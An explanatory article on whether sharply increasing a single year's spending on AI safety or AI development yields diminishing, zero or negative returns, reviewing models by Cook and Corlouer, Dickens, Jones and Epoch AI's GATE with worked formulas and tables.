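# Returns to Very Large AI Spending Within a Single Year: Diminishing, Zero or Negative

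## What it means for a year's AI spending to have diminishing, zero or negative returns

The returns to spending on artificial intelligence (AI) are whatever the money achieves, such as research results, working machines, profit or a lower risk of disaster. Last year's results are a fair guide to what the next dollar will achieve when a budget grows by a few per cent a year, but a much poorer guide when the budget multiplies. Suppose a field spent $1 billion last year and spends $10 billion this year. The extra $9 billion might achieve nine times as much as the first billion did, about the same amount, or nothing, or it might leave the field worse off than if nobody had spent it.

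The question applies to both safety spending and development spending. Safety spending pays for research, policy work and advocacy intended to make advanced AI less dangerous. Development spending pays for building and running AI, mainly for chips, data centres, power and researchers. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave a little under $0.6 billion in 2025 and expect to give about $1.9 billion in 2026, though some of that money is counted twice and the largest funder's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Development spending runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

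Spending on AI safety could plausibly grow tenfold in one year. The technology news site TNW reports that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would add about $37 billion in donations across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models funding for AI safety in a strict sense. In its base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, of which the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast, and the $0.92 billion depends on assumptions about the field's capacity that nobody has yet been able to test.

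The question took its present form after *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) modelled how fast funders should spend to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) go well. The model assumed that returns fall gradually as spending rises but never reach zero. Commenters wondered whether much higher spending would in fact achieve a little more, achieve nothing more, or do harm.

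### Total, average and marginal return

The total return is everything a year's spending achieves. The average return is that total divided by the number of dollars spent. The marginal return is what the last dollar adds, or the last billion dollars in a table with coarse steps. The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units of progress.

| Spent in the year | Total return | Average per $1 billion | Added by the last $1 billion |
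|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $2 billion | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| $3 billion | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| $4 billion | 90 | 22.5 | 0 |
| $5 billion | 85 | 17 | −5 |

At $4 billion, this field has produced an average of 22.5 units per billion, but the fourth billion added nothing. An evaluator who looked at the programme as a whole might well recommend more of the same. At $5 billion the average is still a respectable 17 units, even though the fifth billion reduced the total from 90 units to 85.

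A donor with one more billion to give needs the figure in the last column. That column is the hardest to fill in because nobody observes what the field would have achieved without the final grant. The question about the extra nine billion is slightly different, since it concerns the sum of all the marginal returns along the way. In the table, going from $1 billion to $5 billion adds 35 units overall, even though the last step is a loss.

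The average also misleads because it leaves out timing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford on how to prioritise research, points out that the average value of research is the right figure only if work left undone today could never be done later. Usually somebody would do it later, so the extra dollar buys the same result sooner, which may be worth much less than the result itself.

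### Four curves

A within-year returns curve, f(x), shows what spending x billion dollars in one year achieves.

The power curve is f(x) = x^η, where η (eta) is the returns exponent. Returns diminish whenever η is below 1. With η at 0.5, ten times the money achieves 3.2 times as much. With η at 0.3, it achieves only twice as much, so the extra $9 billion achieves about as much as the first $1 billion. The marginal return is ηx^(η−1), which is always η times the average return. A field on a power curve therefore cannot have a good average return and a marginal return of zero, unlike the invented field at $4 billion.

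Language model training is a well-known case of diminishing returns. In a comment on the economics blog Econlib, the pseudonymous writer gwern notes that developers had measured the falling returns to data, found that they followed power laws, and designed their models accordingly: "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish." Those power laws relate a model's performance to its training data, not a company's results to its annual budget, which must first be spent on hiring, construction and purchasing.

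On a logarithmic curve, f(x) = a + b ln x, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount. The marginal return is b/x, so the last dollar of a $10 billion budget adds a tenth as much as the last dollar of a $1 billion budget. On a power curve with η at 0.5, it adds about a third as much. Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many unlike problems. He says it should hold only over a reasonable range, because returns may be higher when a field is very young and lower when it is nearly exhausted. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship, which is a power curve with η at 0.5, in new ones. If AI safety still counts as a new field, this suggests that its returns diminish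 more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies, although Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of contributors measures progress.

On both the power curve and the logarithmic curve, the marginal return shrinks towards zero as spending grows but always stays positive, and the total return grows without limit. A model built on either curve therefore rules out zero and negative returns, whatever figures are entered.

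A capped curve rises to a limit and then stays flat. A simple version is f(x) = min(x, c)^η, where c is the field's absorptive capacity, the most it can spend well in a year with its present people, projects and organisations. If c is $3 billion and η is 0.5, the capped curve matches the power curve up to $3 billion. At $10 billion the field achieves 1.7 times what it achieves at $1 billion, compared with 3.2 times on the power curve, because the last $7 billion add nothing. A smoother formula, 1 − e^(−x/c), approaches its limit without reaching it, so the marginal return is never exactly zero. At ten times c, however, the marginal return is less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting value, which is too small to matter to a donor.

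Past data may not reveal whether a cap exists. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about effort spent on thinking rather than money, points out that progress towards a fixed best possible result can look logarithmic over a wide range of effort. So even if a logarithm fits a field's budgets up to $1 billion, there could still be a cap at $3 billion.

The returns curve is hump-shaped when the harm from spending grows in proportion to the money and the good grows more slowly. In a formula, f(x) = x^η − hx, where h is the harm per billion dollars. The textbook case is a factory floor so crowded that each new worker gets in the way of the others. Something similar could happen to a charitable field that became known for spending carelessly. With η at 0.5 and h at 0.2, $1 billion achieves 0.8 units, the peak of 1.25 comes at $6.25 billion, and $10 billion achieves 1.16.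 Going from $1 billion to $10 billion therefore does some good, but the field would have done better to stop at $6.25 billion and save the rest. "Negative returns" can mean that the last dollar does harm, which here happens above $6.25 billion, or that the year's spending as a whole does more harm than good, which happens only above $25 billion.

### A year's flow and the stock it adds to

Spending is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while the knowledge, trained people and data centres it builds up are stocks. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare the two to a bathtub in which research spending is the water coming through the tap, know-how is the water level, and obsolescence is a leak. A firm can increase its spending instantly, but its stock of know-how takes time to change.

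Confusing annual spending with cumulative spending can throw an estimate out by a factor of ten. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research budgets grow by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by 0.6 months a year, so under logarithmic returns each 3 per cent increase in resources is worth 0.6 months. If the budget rises tenfold for one year and "resources" means that year's budget, the rule gives nearly four extra years of healthy life, which is hard to believe for any medical budget. If "resources" means everything ever spent on the field, the extra money adds only about nine years' worth of spending to a total of about 34, and the gain is around five months. The evidence for logarithmic returns mostly comes from fields that grew steadily for decades, where annual and cumulative spending rise in step and both interpretations fit equally well, so it doesn't establish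 the shape of the curve within a single year.

Dierickx and Cool argue that holding research spending at a given rate for some period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half the period, just as two years of business school teach more than one year with double the classes. They regard this as the ordinary law of diminishing returns with time as the fixed input, and they cite studies of industrial research from the 1960s in support.

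On the power curve, spreading a sum x evenly over T years achieves T × (x/T)^η, which is T^(1−η) times what the same sum achieves in one year. With η at 0.5, $10 billion spread over ten years achieves 3.2 times as much as $10 billion spent at once. On the capped curve with its limit at $3 billion, it achieves nearly six times as much, because no year's spending reaches the limit. This arithmetic leaves out the leak in the tub and the serious possibility that, for AI, ten years is too long to wait.

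It also treats the curve as fixed, but a field's capacity to use money can grow, so a dollar with no good use in 2028 may have an excellent one five years later. In PierreChuzeville's base case, funding that the field cannot yet use accumulates to about $20 billion between 2028 and 2032. In 2033 the field can absorb the whole $6.84 billion a year for the first time, and by 2035 it can absorb more than twice that.

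Speeding up a project does not always raise its cost, however. The study *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019) covers 459 oil and gas investments made between 1997 and 2010, and only 12 per cent of them would have cost more if the firm had sped them up. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by completing it one month sooner. This is good evidence that not every project already runs at its cheapest speed. But speeding up one project by a month, in an industry with long experience of such projects, is a much smaller change than a whole field multiplying its budget in a year.

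Modellers have some choice over the length of the spending period, and it affects what their models can show. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a forum post, models safety donors who set their budget once per decade, because yearly decisions would have made the calculation unmanageable. In this model, spending the whole budget in the first January works exactly as well as spreading it over ten years, so the model can't show whether returns fall when a very large amount is spent in a single year.

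### Returns in capability, money and safety

The same AI spending can have a high return by one measure and a low return by another, so the measure also needs to be specified. Three are common: AI capability or research progress, money for the investor, and the chance of a good outcome, meaning roughly that advanced AI arrives without a catastrophe.

A debate from November 2024 illustrates all three. The press reported that three leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from expensive new models, though the slowdown proved brief. Scott Sumner, an economist writing on Econlib, took this as a sign of diminishing returns to data and said that whether it was good or bad news depends on how much weight one gives to the risks of superintelligent AI. One reader had no idea what it meant for humanity but expected it to hurt most of the firms with billion-dollar valuations and no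 net revenue. So the disappointing progress in capability was probably bad for investors and possibly good for safety.

Capability can also be measured in several ways. In the same discussion, gwern distinguished several ways the new models might have fallen short. They might predict text less well than planned, predict it well but stop improving on tests of skill, or improve on those tests but still leave users unimpressed. Returns could be falling steeply on one of these measures and hardly at all on another.

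The unit used to measure returns can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose capability grows as the square root of spending, x, and revenue is three times capability, with spending and revenue in billions of dollars. An investor subtracts spending from revenue, so profit is 3√x − x, which rises and then falls even though capability keeps rising. Spending $1 billion earns a profit of $2 billion, and profit peaks when spending reaches $2.25 billion. Spending $10 billion loses about $0.5 billion, although the resulting AI is about 3.2 times as capable as the one built for $1 billion. The curve for the chance of a good outcome has a different shape because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if research output grows steadily, its contribution to that chance must eventually level off.

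Returns can also turn negative while research is going well. If a large safety programme draws attention to how powerful AI might become, and investors respond by putting more money into building it, the programme can produce excellent papers that year but leave less time to use them before powerful AI arrives.

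## How models of AI safety spending turn a year's money into progress

Any model of safety spending needs a rule for converting a year's budget into progress, and that rule largely determines the estimated effect of a tenfold increase. In Cook and Corlouer's model, ten times the money buys twice as much research in a year. In a second model it buys ten times as much research, and in a third it buys very nearly ten times as large a cut in the risk of extinction.

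### From a budget to a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research means the ability to make AGI go well given complete control over the system, so it includes trained researchers and safe models as well as technical knowledge. Influence means the degree of control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal connections or laws. Cook and Corlouer represent each as a stock whose size is a single number.

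Invested money grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 per cent. The stock of research, R, grows like this:

growth in research per year = x^η × R^a − 0.03R

Here x is the year's research spending in millions of dollars and η is the returns exponent. The exponent a determines whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. It is positive if earlier results open up many questions that people can work on separately, and negative if the field comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect is stronger and set a to zero, which removes R^a from the equation. The last term is depreciation, the share of the stock (about 3 per cent) that becomes obsolete each year.

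Influence, I, follows a similar equation, with y for the year's spending on it and its own value of η:

growth in influence per year = y^η × I^b × c − 0.25I

The exponent b is 0.3, because people who already have some influence tend to find it easier to gain more. The factor c stands for competition. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, as more organisations develop AI and more groups try to sway them. The same spending then yields a fiftieth of the influence it yielded in 2015. Influence also wears off quickly, and half of it is gone in 2.8 years. (The published equation has the wrong sign for this term, given the value in the appendix, but the half-life makes the intention clear.)

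The two stocks combine into "preparedness", S, for which Cook and Corlouer use a standard formula from economics:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The 0.3 in this formula controls how far one stock can substitute for the other, and is not a returns exponent. If it were 1, research could replace influence completely, and the lower it is, the more the scarcer stock limits preparedness. The choice of 0.3 reflects a view that the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 depend on the units of the two stocks, so users have to choose them by looking at the model's graphs.

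Preparedness then determines the chance of success if AGI arrives that year:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S0)))

This is an S-shaped curve, where l sets the steepness and S0 is the preparedness needed for a 50 per cent chance. In the standard case, the chance would have been 10 per cent if AGI had arrived in 2022. An extra unit of preparedness raises the chance 2.8 times as much at 50 per cent as at 10 per cent, and its effect shrinks again above 50 per cent. So while the chance is below 50 per cent, extra spending can bring diminishing returns in research even as each additional piece of research does more for safety than the one before.

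The last step is to multiply each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, discount the result by 2 per cent a year to allow for other catastrophes, and add up the results for all years. The best spending schedule is the one that gives the largest total.

### The returns exponents

The effect of a sudden rise in spending depends mostly on η. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research (90 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.2 for influence (0.1 to 0.5).

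These values have little evidence behind them. Cook, who supplied them, writes, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. The influence figure is based on the wide range of spending on influence, from about $100,000 a year for one community builder to about $100 million for an investment in an AI company, which suggests that returns diminish steeply. For research, the post mentions citations and votes on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, as possible sources of an estimate, but it doesn't report one.

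The table shows what each value implies when a year's budget grows tenfold.

| Returns exponent | Year's output, compared with before | Value of the last dollar, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (bottom of both ranges) | 1.3 times | 13% |
| 0.2 (central value for influence) | 1.6 times | 16% |
| 0.3 (central value for research) | 2.0 times | 20% |
| 0.5 (top of the range for influence) | 3.2 times | 32% |
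| 0.6 (top of the range for research) | 4.0 times | 40% |

A sudden tenfold increase in spending adds about 26 per cent to the year's research output at the bottom of the range and almost 300 per cent at the top. The value of the increase is therefore uncertain by a factor of about eleven, even if we accept the power curve. Wagner-Döbler found an η of 0.5 for new fields, which is well above the central value.

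Doubling research growth for one year also has only a small effect on the total stock of research. Cook and Corlouer guess that funders had spent $198 million on safety research since 2005, with spending growing by 25 per cent a year, which implies about $40 million in the latest year. With those figures in the research equation, spending $400 million instead of $40 million for a single year makes the stock only about 10 per cent larger.

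### Recommended spending and the gains from it

With these inputs, the best schedule is to spend between 5 and 35 per cent of the funder's capital each year for the rest of the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent. The best rate depends on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make AGI go well.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
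|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The capital was about $4 billion, so 3 per cent came to $120 million a year and 35 per cent to $1.4 billion. The equations add no extra cost for making that nearly twelvefold increase in one year rather than ten.

The $4 billion was a guess made in October 2022, based on a rough share of the $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook later hoped to redo the work with less money and earlier dates for AGI. In this model, a smaller fund should spend a smaller share of its capital each year, while an earlier AGI date calls for a larger share. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to budgets in 2026.

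The best schedule generally does 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the returns on the investments. Its gain over continuing at the current rate is given as 5 to 35 per cent in the version of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, but as 15 to 50 per cent in the version on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which helped to fund the work. Neither range quite fits the table printed in both versions, where the best schedule's gains over spending a constant 4 per cent a year run from 1.6 per cent (hard, 2050) to 39 per cent (medium, 2030).

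These gains look small relative to the changes in spending, partly because the exponents are low. Tripling a year's research budget raises that year's research growth by only 39 per cent.

Cook and Corlouer also varied the size of the whole fund. The discounted chance of success is 0.09 with $400 million, 0.32 with $4 billion (the standard case) and 0.67 with $40 billion. Multiplying the standard fund by ten roughly doubles the chance of success, but each billion above $4 billion adds, on average, less than a sixth as much to that chance as each billion between $400 million and $4 billion. These results assume the funder can spread the money over many years, which a funder who has to spend it all in one year can't do.

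The recommended spending rates are much lower when the inputs can vary. In November 2022, Cook reported a simulation in *Tristan Cook's Quick takes* (Cook, 2021), a running thread of notes. The simulation drew nearly all its inputs at random from plausible ranges, and the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent of capital a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. Cook described these results as preliminary because the simulation used few samples. The recommended rates are still above 3 per cent, but by a factor of two or three rather than twelve.

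Cook and Corlouer offer a second model as further support for higher spending. In it, the funder uses a broader stock of people, skills and trust to produce work that is useful immediately but soon becomes outdated. This model uses the same exponent of 0.3, with the same range, so its agreement with the main model is not evidence that the returns curve has the right shape. Oddly, its heaviest spending comes after the single most likely date for AGI. They attribute this to the stock's fast growth, which makes waiting worthwhile, but one commenter wondered whether it was a sign that the model was wrong.

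### What the power curve rules out

Research and influence both follow power curves in the model, so returns can't be zero or negative. The S-shaped curve flattens only once success is nearly certain, not when the field runs out of researchers or projects. The model barely accounts for damage to the funder's reputation. Cook and Corlouer mention that a movement might come to look suspicious for amassing power, but in the equations this would only make further influence more expensive. It could not destroy influence the funder already had.

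The model also uses the same exponent every year, which Cook and Corlouer list as one of its limitations. They thought funders in 2022 had too little capacity to vet proposals and too few good projects that could grow. Grantmakers could ease both problems by starting new projects, so returns might diminish less steeply later.

They also considered adding an adjustment cost, which would make returns depend on past spending, so that a field that scaled up slowly would get more from its money than one that scaled up quickly. They left it out because it would have complicated the model and might have made it unsolvable. That was reasonable for comparing spending schedules over decades, but it is a serious gap for questions about a single year. In the model, a field that jumps from $120 million to $1.4 billion in January does as much new research that year as one that took a decade to reach the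 same budget.

The model has an optional setting for rushed spending during a "fire alarm", a period of perhaps six months in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy little research by then, so they set η at 0.05, which means that ten times the money yields only 12 per cent more research. Some of their reasons are specific to the final months before AGI, such as the most useful work happening inside a few secure laboratories. Others, such as poor coordination and wasted effort, could apply to any sudden large increase in spending. The main results leave out the fire alarm and set η at 0.3 throughout.

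The model makes two further assumptions that matter for large budgets. The first is that safety spending does not affect when AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that large safety budgets could speed up investment in AI, but on balance they did not expect the links between safety work and AI progress to change the results much. The second is that outside research, such as work in universities, can be ignored, which they regard as probably the model's biggest weakness. Leaving it out does no harm if there is little of it, but if there is a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters.

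In March 2023 Cook was still confident that funders should be spending at a higher rate, mainly because AGI seemed likely to arrive this century. But he also listed beliefs that would make him favour a lower rate, including that there are few good opportunities to spend a lot of money now.

### Several funders, and a problem with units

The economist Philip Trammell reviewed the post and thought its general approach sound, provided that one actor controls the whole budget and nobody else reacts to that actor's decisions. Finding the best schedule is then an optimisation problem, and a modeller can include many complications. If several funders each control part of the budget, the best plan for each depends on what the others do, and the problem becomes a game that is soon too hard to solve. Trammell had himself modelled the problem as a simple game, which is partly why he reached different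 conclusions. He was not sure which approach suits AI safety better.

When a field has several funders, a large donation by one changes the returns for the others. If η is 0.3 and a new donor adds $9 billion to the field's $1 billion research budget, every other donor's next dollar produces a fifth as much progress as before. Those donors may do better to save their money for a later year or give it to another cause, in which case the total budget would rise by less than $9 billion.

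Cook replied that funders in this field have similar enough goals to count as one actor. He also guessed that their work did little to change how AI companies behave. The single-actor assumption was more plausible in 2022, when he and Corlouer assumed that Open Philanthropy accounted for two-thirds of all spending. In Manifund's figures for 2026, the largest funder accounts for only about half.

Trammell also found an error in the fire-alarm part of the model. The value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money, which should make no difference. Suppose research spending is $100 million, with an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Late spending then achieves about a third as much as early spending if money is measured in millions of dollars, 1 per cent as much if it is measured in dollars, and nearly 1.8 times as much if it is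 measured in billions. Trammell judged the model's mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so the error does not affect them. He proposed using the same exponent before and after the alarm and multiplying the later returns by a constant, which gives the same ratio in any unit. He later commented that he had not computed results with a corrected approach. The error does not affect comparisons of two budgets under a single exponent, so the figure of 2.0 for a tenfold increase in research spending is the same in dollars, millions or billions.

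### A model in which money becomes research at once

Michael Dickens's forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who set their budget once a decade. In his model, money turns into research instantly and at any scale. In effect η is 1, so ten times the money buys ten times the research.

Returns diminish only at a later stage. Nobody knows how much research it will take to make AGI safe, and the model represents this uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the amount. The model assumes that the outcome is good if donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, and that otherwise everyone dies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the median requirement is $10 billion and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The chance of having spent enough is then 16 per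 cent with a total of $1 billion, 50 per cent with $10 billion and 84 per cent with $100 billion. Over this range each tenfold increase adds 34 percentage points, much as on a logarithmic curve, but the chance depends on total spending before AGI arrives, not on any one year's budget.

Dickens's model recommends slower spending than Cook and Corlouer's does, even though it has no penalty for haste. With a median AGI date of about 2050, recommended spending peaks at 3 per cent of capital a year. With a median only ten years away, it is 5 per cent a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. One likely reason is that Dickens gives value to any money left after AGI arrives safely. An earlier draft without this feature recommended spending a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once. The recommended rates therefore depend heavily on what else the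 money could do, and we cannot infer from them how quickly returns fall within a year.

Dickens calls this a toy model and accepts that more money cannot instantly produce more research. A commenter pointed out that the field was short of people rather than money. Dickens agreed that the best spending rate might be irrelevant if it were above 1 per cent a year and a lack of projects limited spending to 1 per cent. But he thought it was still worth knowing, since the field's capacity could grow. He also applied the model to labour instead of money, assuming that effort put into recruiting and training yields a return of 20 per cent a year. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until then, although he was not sure he had modelled this correctly.

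### A limit on what money can achieve

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out what a whole society should be willing to pay. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of this a society should spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk.

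In Jones's standard case, AI has a one-off 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction about ten years from now. Money can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If G is total spending over the decade, measured in years of GDP, the formula amounts to:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^G

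This curve is smooth and capped at the most that money can ever achieve, with no limit on how much a field can use in a year. The model treats the decade as a single period, so spending the money evenly over the decade gives the same result as spending it all in one year.

The best spending in this case is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. That would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction. At that level, the last dollar reduces the risk by a third as much as the first.

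The result is very sensitive to how well the money works.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 12.5% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of it | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of it | 0 |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the total risk, instead of 50% | 20.8% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of it | 5.9% |
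| Money can remove at most 10% of it | 0 |

The best budget is slightly lower when spending is highly effective, because less money is needed, and much lower when spending is ineffective. Below a certain level of effectiveness, the best budget is zero. The first dollar would still reduce the risk, but people would gain more by consuming it. This cannot happen on a power curve, because the first dollar of the year has an unlimited marginal return, so some spending is always worthwhile.

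Jones had no measurement of how effective spending would be, so he ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, in which spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent of the risk. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was zero in 33 per cent of the simulations and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent, so under these assumptions a society should usually spend either nothing or a great deal.

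One per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than 150 times what the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. Present budgets are therefore at the start of Jones's curve, where it is almost a straight line. In his standard case, spending $20 billion a year for a decade instead of $2 billion would remove almost exactly ten times as much risk. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent, the same increase would only double the research produced each year. The results differ because the models use different formulas, not because of conflicting evidence. Jones chose a curve to describe spending that could reach trillions of dollars, while Cook and Corlouer chose an exponent for a field that was spending about $100 million a year. Neither model draws on data from a field whose budget multiplied within a year.

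## How models of AI development treat a sudden rise in spending

Models of AI development also need a rule for turning a year's money into progress. Many of them start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, thirty years before his work on extinction risk. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to the algorithms behind AI. In its simplest form:

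improvement per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the amount of compute (computing power) they use. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same performance. Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress, meaning the rate at which efficiency grows:

pace = R^λ × A^(−β)

The parallelisation exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much research speeds up when more people or machines work on it at the same time. The usual reason for setting it below 1 is that teams may unknowingly work on the same idea, which happens much more often with a hundred teams than with two. The arithmetic is the same as for η, so with λ at 0.5, ten times the input gives 3.2 times the pace. In practice λ also has to cover other reasons why a larger effort produces less per unit of input, such as weaker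 recruits and less promising projects.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones. It matters more over several years than within a single year. If a company multiplies its research input by ten on 1 January, it still has the same algorithms that day, so the immediate change in the pace of improvement depends only on λ.

### What past growth reveals about λ

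Researchers can learn little about λ on its own from the history of AI. If progress has kept a steady pace, R^λ must have grown at the same rate as A^β, so the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input equals λ/β. With good data on both growth rates, researchers can calculate this ratio but not either exponent separately.

Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year. One estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2. A ratio of 1 is consistent with λ and β both being 0.2 or both being 0.8, but ten times the research input gives 1.6 times the pace in the first case and 6.3 times in the second. The two cases would look the same in the historical record and differ only after a sudden rise in spending.

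The research institute Epoch AI sets λ to 0.4 in its model of AI and the world economy, described in *GATE* (2025). The value comes from an earlier study, which estimated it for human labour on the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because the data for it were by far the best, and says that it relies on the figure only weakly. A chess program is very different from a frontier language model, whose developers need expensive experiments as well as good ideas.

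Epoch AI then multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, because it assumes that a 1 per cent rise in research spending increases research labour by only 0.35 per cent. GATE uses λ for this number too, but it is a returns exponent (η) because it relates progress to money. The table shows the central case and the two ends of the range.

| | Parallelisation exponent (λ) | Extra labour per 1% more money | Returns exponent (η) | Pace with ten times the money |
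|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.25% | 0.0625 | 1.2 times |
| Central | 0.4 | 0.35% | 0.14 | 1.4 times |
| High | 1 | 1% | 1 | 10 times |

(GATE's own table of software parameters swaps the low and central values, but the explanation beneath it makes the intention clear.)

The central value implies that returns diminish much faster than Cook and Corlouer assumed for safety research. Doubling the pace of AI research would take about 140 times the money, compared with ten times in their model. But the range is so wide that a tenfold increase in spending could raise the pace by anywhere from 15 to 900 per cent.

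A one-year surge has some value even in the central case. GATE starts with software research spending of $5 billion a year and algorithmic efficiency growing at 70 per cent a year. At that budget, algorithms become about 1.9 times as efficient over the first year. With $50 billion, they become about 2.3 times as efficient, so the extra $45 billion lets all existing AI hardware do 23 per cent more useful work. A surge in hardware research would do less in its first year, because better chip designs improve only the chips that companies buy afterwards.

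### From research to chips

GATE builds on an earlier model by Tom Davidson, who worked on it for the funder Open Philanthropy and explains its lessons in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson's model estimates how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human level. According to slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Spending raises effective compute by funding more chips, better chips and better algorithms.

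The model makes returns diminish within a year by applying a "parallelisation penalty", which raises each year's research input to a power below 1 before it is added to the cumulative total. The model also allows for delays in building chip factories. Like Cook and Corlouer's model, it rules out zero and negative returns to research spending. Heavy spending can even lead to more spending later, because better AI automates more tasks, earns more money and attracts more investment.

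GATE adds an explicit adjustment cost for chips. Let g be the new compute that the world adds in a year, as a share of the stock it already has. Let m be the money spent on it, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at ordinary prices. The formula in *GATE* then simplifies to:

m = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

The number a is the adjustment timescale, roughly the time in which the industry can double the stock without serious extra cost. Epoch AI sets it at two years, after a study of 635 chip factories which found that construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years. The exponent χ (chi) controls how steeply costs rise. Economists often use 2 for ordinary capital such as machinery, but Epoch AI uses 4, with a range of 3 to 5, because the supply chain for AI chips is unusually hard to expand. That choice is a judgement, not an estimate from data. With these values:

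| Money spent, compared with the value of existing compute | Compute added at ordinary prices | Compute added in GATE | Compute bought by the last dollar, compared with ordinary prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 10% | 8% | 64% |
| 1 times | 100% | 37% | 19% |
| 10 times | 1,000% | 100% | 3.7% |
| 100 times | 10,000% | 216% | 0.7% |

Under the formula, a buyer who spends ten times the value of all existing AI hardware in a single year only doubles the stock of hardware. At very high spending, the formula approximates a power law with exponent η = 0.25, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about 1.8 times as much new compute.

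GATE also includes limits on algorithms and hardware, but they are too distant to matter within a year. Algorithmic progress slows as efficiency approaches 10,000 times its starting level. The Earth's capacity to shed heat limits the compute that can run to about a billion times what $200 billion buys at the model's starting prices. In GATE, AI spending can leave people worse off only by displacing consumption they would have preferred, and the model's planner always stops before that point.

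### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

Epoch AI reports that, even with these steep costs, the best AI investment for 2025 in GATE's simulations is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

The main reason is the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and in GATE, AI eventually does all of their work. A planner who weighs that value against the cost of chips will keep buying them long after they have become very expensive, because on a smooth curve every extra dollar still brings full automation slightly closer.

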